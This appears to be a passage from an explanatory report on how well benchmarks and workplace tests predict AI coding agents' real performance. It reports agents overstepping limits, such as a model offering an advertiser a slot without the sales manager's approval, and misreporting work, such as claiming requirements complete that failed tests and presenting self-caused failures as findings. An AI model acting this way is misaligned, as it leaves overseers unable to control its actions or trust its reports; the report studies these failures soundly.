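The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored lower on the later test because that test's tasks and criteria are harder. The choice of tasks also strongly affects scores within version 1.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50.

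In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison. That score can be compared with Opus 5.5's 45.5% on the same version, but not with its 54.6% on version 1.1, which would wrongly suggest that the newer model is worse. The 3.6-point lead on version 2.0 is small enough that chance could matter.

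### How far can outsiders check FrontierCode?

Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't see or dispute the blockers, apart from published examples such as `LOG_WARNING`. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results, but it takes them from Cognition's own leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the ranking, because SWE-2 in the table above is its own model. The results don't look like simple favouritism, though, because SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models compared on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Its developers may have fitted it too closely to the older version, but Kimi K3, which isn't a Cognition model, lost slightly more points.

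FrontierCode's main accuracy claim is unclear because Lu and colleagues state it in two ways. They first say that its rate of wrong acceptances is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later in the same post, they apply the figure to all grading errors, including wrong rejections, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". Datacurve estimated that SWE-Bench Pro has 8.5% wrong acceptances and 24% wrong rejections. If both are shares of all attempts, FrontierCode would have about 1.6% wrong acceptances under the first claim, which doesn't cover wrong rejections, and about 6.2% errors in total under the second. Lu and colleagues say the result comes from an analysis of agents' runs, but don't explain who decided which verdicts were correct.

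### Calculating quality from the code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates two measures of quality that don't require a judge, while an agent repeatedly extends its own program. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other programming languages, more complex searches and automatic corrections. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work from its earlier design.

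The first measure, *erosion*, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent routes through a function, which is roughly one more than its number of branching points. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and eight 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, or 160 together, so erosion is 50%. The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

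Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' code and 0.34 for 473 human-written Python projects. Those projects were mostly older and had developed differently, so the comparison is rough. However, little-known hobby projects averaged 0.33, so the attention popular projects receive doesn't explain the gap.

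Anyone with the code can repeat these calculations and get the same answer, which is a clear advantage over a model judge. They also reveal gradual decline that a reviewer of a single patch might miss. But the formulas don't account for the code's purpose. Splitting the large function in the example into two with a complexity of 8 each would cut erosion from 50% to zero, even if the split made the program harder to follow. Neither formula is designed to detect that a warning uses `LOG_WARNING` for its first line only.

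Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. When told to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5 reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, although quality generally still declined from stage to stage. But the number of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 29 to 18, when it should have risen if lower erosion made programs easier to extend. The instructions may have distracted the agent from correctness, and tasks with at most eight stages may be too short for cleaner code to help.

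## What can be borrowed from the way employers assess staff?

An employer hiring a programmer has to predict years of work from a few hours of evidence. Someone choosing a coding agent has a similar problem, and many ways of testing agents resemble the ways employers test people. Psychologists have spent decades checking how well employers' methods predict performance at work. There is much less evidence of this kind for agents, so evaluators can borrow the methods more safely than the findings about people.

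### The methods and their counterparts

Before testing anyone, an employer does a *job analysis*, listing the tasks in the job, how often each comes up and how much it matters, and then chooses tests to match. Few coding benchmarks start this way. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, for example, comes from Django because that project supplied many usable pull requests. If a job consists of 50% bug fixes, 30% new features and 20% reviewing colleagues' code, and an agent succeeds at 80%, 40% and 10% of these, it can handle 54% of the job's tasks. The same agent would score 80% on a benchmark made only of bug fixes.

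A job analysis would also include work that depends on other people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 prominent benchmarks, fewer than a quarter of which are presented as testing any such work.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, used prices to measure how much each task mattered. It contained more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and OpenAI reported how much of the money each model would have earned. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000. Employers can easily understand prices, but a job's price also depends on how urgent the job was and how many freelancers wanted it.

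In a *work sample*, the candidate does part of the actual job. Most coding benchmarks are work samples, although they leave out much of the job besides coding.

In a *structured interview*, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by the same criteria. *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates’ Job Outcomes* divides this structure into what to ask and how to evaluate. A benchmark with fixed tasks and a rubric has both. Trying an agent for an afternoon and forming an impression is the equivalent of an unstructured interview.

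An *assessment centre* is a procedure in which trained assessors watch candidates work through several simulated situations, such as a full inbox or a meeting with an angry customer. The counterpart for an agent is a simulated company in which it has to deal with colleagues. In a *trial period*, a new employee does the real job under supervision, and an employer can try out an agent in the same way.

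### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means

Psychologists express the validity of a hiring method as the correlation between people's scores and their later or current job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't help to predict performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, recalculated these figures from earlier collections of studies and compared them with an influential summary from 1998:

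| Method | Revised estimate | 1998 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.38 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* can be turned into the chance that the higher scorer of two random candidates is also the better worker:

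chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If two applicants take a work sample test (*r* = 0.33), the one who scores higher has a 61% chance of being the better performer. The figure is 64% for a structured interview and 56% for an unstructured one, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A company that hires many people gains more than these figures suggest. If it takes the top 10% of applicants on a work sample, its recruits will on average perform at about the level of the 72nd percentile of all applicants, though it can't be confident about any one of them.

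### The dispute over the older estimates

Most of the disagreement concerns *range restriction*. Companies know only how the people they hired performed. If they hired those people for their high test scores, the scores of their staff vary less than those of all applicants, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it is. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the applicants' scores varied. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, every study in the American database behind the 1998 estimate for cognitive ability lacked this figure, so Hunter, who analysed the database in 1983, had to estimate it.

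That estimate began as an observed correlation of 0.28. Hunter raised it to 0.36 to correct for inconsistency in supervisors' ratings, and then by another 42%, to 0.51, to correct for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but not the second. The employers in those studies had not used the test scores to hire, so their hiring could narrow the range of scores among their staff only indirectly, through whatever method they had used instead. A correction as large as Hunter's would require that method to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more, but the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find were about 0.50.

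For work samples, a newer analysis of 54 studies replaced a source from 1974. All but one of the studies tested existing employees. The observed correlation between work-sample scores and job performance was 0.26, which rose to 0.33 after a correction for imperfect measures of performance.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the practical consequences. Several psychologists objected, arguing that the new figures come mostly from undoing earlier corrections, and that this involves too many subjective decisions. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests for admission to medical and similar courses, reports that Sackett and colleagues would raise a raw correlation by up to 30%, while critics would raise it by between 30% and more than 70%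 under typical admissions conditions. The raw correlation of 0.26 for work samples would then rise to at most 0.34 under Sackett and colleagues' approach, and to from 0.34 to 0.44 or more under the critics' approach. Even at 0.44, differences in test scores would account for only about a fifth of the differences in performance.

### What a pass says about a person and about an agent

Anthropic used a take-home test to choose engineers who make programs run faster. More than 1,000 candidates took it, and each had a few hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate had within the two-hour limit. The model made several attempts in parallel and submitted one chosen from them, which no candidate could do.

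A person who does well on this test must have spent years learning to program, read technical documentation and find mistakes. The employer can reasonably expect them to fix a simple bug and notice when an instruction makes no sense, although the test covers neither. People who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. For example, tests of cognitive ability correlate at 0.48 with job knowledge and 0.38 with work samples, according to older figures that Sackett and colleagues cite. The employer will also interview the candidate, which may reveal obvious gaps.

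Claude's result shows that the model could solve this kind of problem under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on other tasks or under other conditions. In METR's data, some models with time horizons of many hours occasionally fail tasks that a person finishes in minutes. Anthropic also pointed out that the test doesn't measure communication or collaboration.

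Skills go together in models to some extent. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' scores on an index of general capability with their behaviour in a simulated office. The index correlated at 0.87 with most of what the researchers measured, but at only 0.30 with keeping information confidential. The second figure is very uncertain because there were so few models (the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.70), though their tests suggest that it is lower than the first.

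The correlation of 0.87 isn't comparable with the much lower ones in the table of hiring methods, because the 15 models range from weak to very strong, while applicants for one job tend to be more alike. Range restriction is also a problem when choosing between the best few agents. If their index scores vary only a quarter as much as those of all 15 models, the standard formula reduces the correlation from 0.87 to about 0.40. A benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones may therefore be a poor guide to which of the top few would do a job best.

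Another difference is that a model's training data may contain the exact test and its solution, whereas an applicant may have practised on similar problems or seen a leaked question. Anthropic has since published the original take-home test, so a high score from a later model would be weaker evidence of ability.

The number of copies a company runs also matters, because copies of one agent may share the same weaknesses, while programmers' weaknesses differ. If a company employs 100 programmers and each has a 5% chance of misreading a rule about customer data, about five will misread it, and a colleague may notice. If it runs 100 copies of one agent with the same instructions, most of them may make the same mistake. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5's failed patches for a task tended to resemble each other.

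Agents are also easier to test than people because they can be copied. An evaluator can give the same task to 100 copies of an agent, none of which remembers the other attempts, whereas a person repeating the task would remember the earlier ones.

### What happened to the test for people

The take-home test also became less useful for judging candidates, who could submit a model's work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, analyse this problem for tests in which people may use AI. They call the success rate of someone who just submits the AI's answer the *AI floor*. If *c* is the floor and *F* is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, then:

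chance of passing = P = c + (1 − c)F

The floor multiplies the information that the task gives about the candidate by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is the chance that the AI passes alone and *P* is the chance that the candidate passes with the AI. Suppose the AI alone passes 60% of the time and half the candidates at some level of ability can do the human part. Then *P* is 0.8 and the task is a quarter as informative as it would be without the floor, so the employer needs four such tasks instead of one. If the AI always passes, the tasks give no information about the candidate, however many the employer uses.

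Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of this kind, ran about 700 simulations and found that many familiar ways of making a task harder no longer stop a current model. Anthropic replaced its own test with unusual puzzles that resemble everyday work less. The change may make the test able to distinguish between people again, but it removes some of the realism that makes a work sample persuasive.

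### Work samples need fewer assumptions

Many of the difficulties with the take-home test arise when an employer treats it as a sign of general engineering ability. A work sample can support a narrower conclusion. If an agent has fixed 80 of 100 recent bugs in a company's own repository, the company can expect a similar rate on next month's bugs without knowing the agent's other skills. This assumes that the new bugs will be similar, that the agent couldn't find the old fixes, and that the supplier won't change the model.

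A single task is not enough, however. Research on tests of practical performance has found that how well people do on one task predicts only weakly how well they do on another, as Peh and colleagues report. Scores therefore depend heavily on which tasks each person happens to get. A standard formula estimates how much a longer test helps:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between candidates' scores on two single tasks, and ρₖ is the expected correlation between their scores on two sets of *k* tasks. If ρ is 0.2, scores on two sets of ten tasks correlate at 0.71, and it takes 36 tasks per set to reach 0.90.

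For agents, those need to be 36 different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that models usually either pass every attempt at a given task or fail every attempt, so repeating one task reveals little about the others. A company can run 36 tasks with an agent overnight, but few applicants would agree to so many. Even a test with enough bug fixes to measure that skill precisely can leave out a large part of the job, such as finding out what a customer wants.

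### Simulated companies

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests some of that missing work. The benchmark has 101 programming assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom has a particular role and knows only part of what the agent needs. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a handover text of about 200 words. It can consult a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes, but on average six colleagues hold the decisive requirements. The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note about the finished work.

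The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because an assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement. If an assignment had six independent checks and an agent passed each 63% of the time, it would pass all six only 6% of the time (0.63⁶). So the low completion rate does not by itself prove that agents are bad at working with colleagues.

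But the checks don't seem to be independent. Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, and their pass rate on the tests rose by about 16 percentage points. With six independent checks, completion should have risen from 6% to about 24%, but it did not change. Most of the newly passed tests must have been in assignments where another test still failed, perhaps because many assignments contain a part too hard for the agent even with full instructions.

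Agents also missed some requirements. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it did not return to questions that a colleague had put off. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. This may matter most to an employer, because somebody has to check the work when status reports are so often wrong.

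*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap on a benchmark of payment software by the company Stripe. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

A strict scoring rule doesn't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies in which an agent works a nine-hour day with 15 colleagues. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These are general office tasks and the leading model is newer, so the result doesn't contradict SWE-CoWork's, but it does show that a completion rate from one simulated company can't be generalized to offices as a whole.

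### Work that is easy except for the people

In *CoworkerBench*, the agent works for a day in one of 60 occupations, on tasks that need little technical skill. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a change displaces an advertiser's show. It has to update the listings and tell the right people, but it may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered a new slot without approval.

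This model had the best results overall. It solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% in all three. Averaged over the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people. Within that second group, they passed only 61.3% of the checks on discretion or fairness. Raising the models' reasoning effort led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer cases of doing something forbidden.

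An average score can hide forbidden actions of this kind, and the same problem arises in exams for people. At one medical school, many candidates with high overall marks had missed steps essential for patient safety. Peh and colleagues note that some licensing examinations therefore fail candidates for certain errors, whatever their other marks. FrontierCode's blockers work the same way.

Barres and colleagues also had professionals do some of the agents' workdays, mostly with an AI assistant. On the same checks, the average agent scored 26 points higher than the professionals on technical work and 21 points higher on most work that involved others, but only one point higher on discretion and fairness, which could easily be chance. The comparison favours the agents because the people were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed. It still shows that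 skills are related differently in agents than in people. A person who did the technical work as well as the average agent might be expected to show better judgement about what to keep confidential than these participants did, but the agent was not clearly better than they were.

The study also supports the main lesson of structured interviews, which is to settle the criteria in advance. Five models read 446 runs without the list of checks and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. They often described the forbidden act and approved of it.

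The tasks are not a fair sample of office work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development. This makes the scores lower than they would be on a fair sample, and may favour the models that played no part in the selection.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Tests of people have long used stand-ins. Medical schools train actors to present the same illness to every student. Peh and colleagues also describe the 2015 round of PISA, an international school test, in which pupils solved problems with scripted computer partners so that everyone had the same help. One pilot study found similar problem-solving scores with computer and human partners but higher collaboration scores with the computer, so a stand-in can be good enough for measuring one skill but misleading for another.

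In tests of coding agents, a language model usually stands in for the user. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 72 bug-fixing tasks in which the user reveals information over up to eight messages. A message may describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may suggest the right cause, a wrong one, an irrelevant one or none. The frequency of each message style comes from 20,859 sessions with a company's coding assistant. *UserSWE* fixes the sequence of styles for each task in advance, so every agent faces the same changes in style.

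The ranking depended on how many messages the evaluators allowed. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one message (31.9%), GPT-6 Astra solved the most after eight (81.9%), and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. With 72 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. But the scores after one message and after eight measure different things, and the first matters more to a developer who dislikes long exchanges.

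The user's style can also change what an agent does to the code. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) had an agent attempt the same bug from SWE-bench Verified with several kinds of user. Given the full original issue, the agent fixed the bug by changing one line. When the simulated user made only vague requests, the agent fixed the bug but rewrote so much other code that ten previously passing tests failed. This example comes from a single run with an older, small model, and the pilot covered only 11 tasks, so it illustrates a risk without showing how common it is.

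These results depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real users had written at the same point in 89 recorded sessions. Its simulator works from a list of what the user wanted and why, and a language model rated how similar its replies were to the real ones in content and style. It scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 when it wrote three in a row. Two simpler simulators scored between 25 and 35. Real people wouldn't repeat their own words exactly, so 100 isn't a realistic target, but the drop over three replies suggests that errors build up in a conversation.

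The errors were systematic. In about half of the replays that Kim and colleagues examined, their simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted, such as another round of checks. A different simulator, which followed a script of the user's original messages, had little to say when the agent did something unexpected. In 96% of its replays, it at least once passively accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue. Such a simulator would be easier than a real user for an agent that ignores its user's wishes.

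Some evidence suggests that an imperfect imitation can still rank agents usefully. Kim and colleagues' ranking of five models was closer to one based on real users' sessions than to other published rankings. Barres and colleagues tried three different models as the simulated coworkers and found no significant change in any agent's score. The choice of model therefore mattered little, but all three may be unrealistically patient in the same way. Barres and colleagues accept that their simulated coworkers may be more cooperative than people.

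### Trial periods

A trial period measures how an agent performs on the job itself. The agent works with the actual staff, so the company doesn't need to simulate colleagues. A trial is also easier to arrange for an agent than for a person. The company can limit what the agent may change, give it the same task as an employee and compare the results, and end the trial without dismissing anyone.

A short trial can easily miss rare but serious mistakes. An agent that makes none in 100 tasks could still make them in as many as 3% of tasks over the long run. At that rate, an employee who does a few hundred tasks a year would make several, and the employer could correct the person after the first. If a company runs many copies of an agent that together complete 10,000 tasks a month, they would make 300 serious mistakes a month. The supplier may also replace the model soon after the trial, and the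 company would then need to test the new one before giving it the same freedom.

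## Do scores predict results in real software work?

A benchmark score helps a company choose an agent only if agents with higher scores also get more useful work done at that company. The evidence comes from randomised trials with working programmers, the public records of open-source projects, and companies' tests and records of agents doing the companies' work. In most of this evidence, people chose which work to use an agent for, so the results depend on those choices as well as on the agents.

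### A trial that found a slowdown

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They recorded how long each task took. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks similar on average, so a difference in time should be due to the tools.

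Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) recalls in a later update. But the developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026).

An agent can do well on benchmarks and still slow people down. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its patch takes *r* minutes. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the developer does the task by hand. Then:

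average time with the agent = r + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time only if the time spent instructing it and checking its work (*r*) is less than its chance of success (*p*) multiplied by the time the task takes by hand (*T*). If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the agent succeeds half the time, a developer who redoes failed tasks by hand spends an average of 40 minutes per task when instructing and checking take 10 minutes, but 70 minutes when they take 40. Developers who know a project well finish tasks quickly by hand, which leaves the agent less time to save.

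### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

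The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Those who declined to take part probably expected AI to help them the most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

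Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that all take equally long by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, which saves 23% overall. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 out of a trial, the trial finds a saving of about 16%. If the developer keeps out all 40, it finds 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI will be too low. Time also became harder to record because developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

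TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently predict to some extent where AI would help, and they had most reason to withhold those tasks. But 12% is a modest saving, so either the withheld tasks suited AI much better than the submitted ones, or the developers expected too much.

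METR is considering other designs. If it gave developers fixed tasks, they could no longer choose their own, but they might have to work on code they don't know. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. That would keep developers from withholding particular tasks, but METR expects that more of them would refuse to take part.

Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's impressions. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Participants also estimated that in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI, it had made their own work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value is not the same as speed. Still, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

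### Performance fixes in public projects

Researchers can study public repositories without asking anyone to give up AI. *Merged, Not Measured* examines 1,262 pull requests, across 582 repositories, in which six agents tried to make programs run more efficiently. Of the pull requests that were no longer open, 57% had been merged. Nobody stated a reason for 61% of the rejections.

The researchers ran some of these fixes to test whether they worked as claimed. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes, only six delivered the claimed improvement.

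Merged fixes delivered an improvement more often than rejected ones (60% compared with 26%), which suggests that maintainers' decisions partly reflect quality. But the researchers chose the two samples differently, requiring merged fixes to include a change to the tests and rejected fixes to report a measurement. The check on rejected fixes also used only three runs, mostly with agent-built workloads, so it may have missed real improvements.

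In one case, the agent Devin reported cutting the time for a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, and another approved the patch. The project merged it about an hour after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating Devin's measurement.

Whether a fix was merged depended more on the past records of the agent and the project than on most of what the researchers could measure about the fix itself. Acceptance rose from roughly a third to 70% with the agent's record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had merged. Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them. An agent's merge rate can therefore rise just because people use it in projects that accept more agent pull requests. But a good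 record may also be a sign of quality, since an agent that suits a project will get more of its work merged there.

### Ninety days after the merge

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked at what happened to code after projects accepted it. The study covers 37,623 pull requests that human programmers and five companies' agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier change.

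| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only the revert rates of Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. The comparison has two weaknesses. All the human pull requests come from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but the revert figure for Codex includes thousands of pull requests from other repositories. Kraishan also identified reverts from the commit messages for later changes to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses bad code that a programmer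 rewrote without calling it a revert.

Kraishan's measure of later maintenance has a different problem:

churn = 100 × later changes to the most-changed file / lines in the pull request

Claude Code's patches had a median churn of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people's, but most of that gap may come from patch size. Churn here is the number of later changes per 100 lines of the original patch, and the median patch was 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Two later changes to patches of those sizes would give churn of 0.4 and 3.8, respectively. Without the division by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

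Even so, the data contain little evidence that agents' code needed much more repair than people's. This seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where agents' programs got steadily more tangled as the agents extended them. The results may differ because the agents in SlopCodeBench worked without reviewers, or because poor structure may take longer than 90 days to cause trouble. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

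### How the better agent can have the lower merge rate

The merge rates in Kraishan's table look like a ranking, with Codex almost twice as good as Copilot. But users decide which agent gets which task. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks for each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks merged | 81 of 90 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks merged | 4 of 10 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
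| All tasks merged | 85 of 100 (85%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Agent B does better than Agent A on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall merge rate is 26 points lower because most of its tasks are hard. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each agent had 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, A's merge rate would be 65% and B's would be 72.5%.

A single agent's merge rate may also fall as the agent improves, if users trust it with harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

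Researchers could correct for this if they knew how hard each task was, but public records don't include this information. Patch length is a poor measure of difficulty, because an agent may write 200 lines where 20 would do. Comparing agents within one repository removes differences between projects, but users may still give the agents different work.

People also affect the outcome after an agent submits its patch. *Merged, Not Measured* cites one study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, nearly half of them only after a person had revised the code. Another study it cites found that most agent pull requests get no human review. So a project may merge a patch after someone has repaired it, or without anyone having read it.

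### Tasks inside OpenAI

A company's own records can include tasks that never led to a pull request. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented data on the work its researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
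|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result in its headline as a failure at "core software engineering". That is too broad, because serving models is a specialised field.

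OpenAI has only partly explained how it judges success. For the earlier figures in its September report, it used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may differ from the rest in difficulty. The report doesn't include how often the classifier agreed with the researchers who had requested the work. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable.

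Succeeding "without human intervention" is also a stricter condition than succeeding. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for such tasks by more than half. An agent that starts badly may still recover on most benchmarks, where nobody can step in, but at work a researcher may correct it early to save time, and the task then no longer counts as unaided.

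OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. Suppose a team gives agents only two kinds of task: monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agents are no better at either kind. OpenAI's September report shows a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring, but it also suggests that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding tasks, which would lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by length, as in the table, removes only part of this problem.

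If typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours for October. That is far below METR's own estimates for OpenAI's recent models. Naam's comparison showed a similar gap, though the stricter condition explains some of this one.

Researchers can also measure how much people produce with agents' help. Epoch AI examined merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The hours are models' guesses, however, and a contributor may submit several days' work at once.

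### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models one attempt at each of the same 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, interactive data tools and research planning. Because the tasks were the same, no model could look better by having easier work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee.

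In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the rubric. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model. At 65%, a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

The mistakes were sometimes hard to spot. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the final report might have believed.

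Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Leaving out tasks the models already do well lowers the average score, so the 65% understates how well they do the organisation's work as a whole.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but both were among the models that failed Hong's follow-up test in November.

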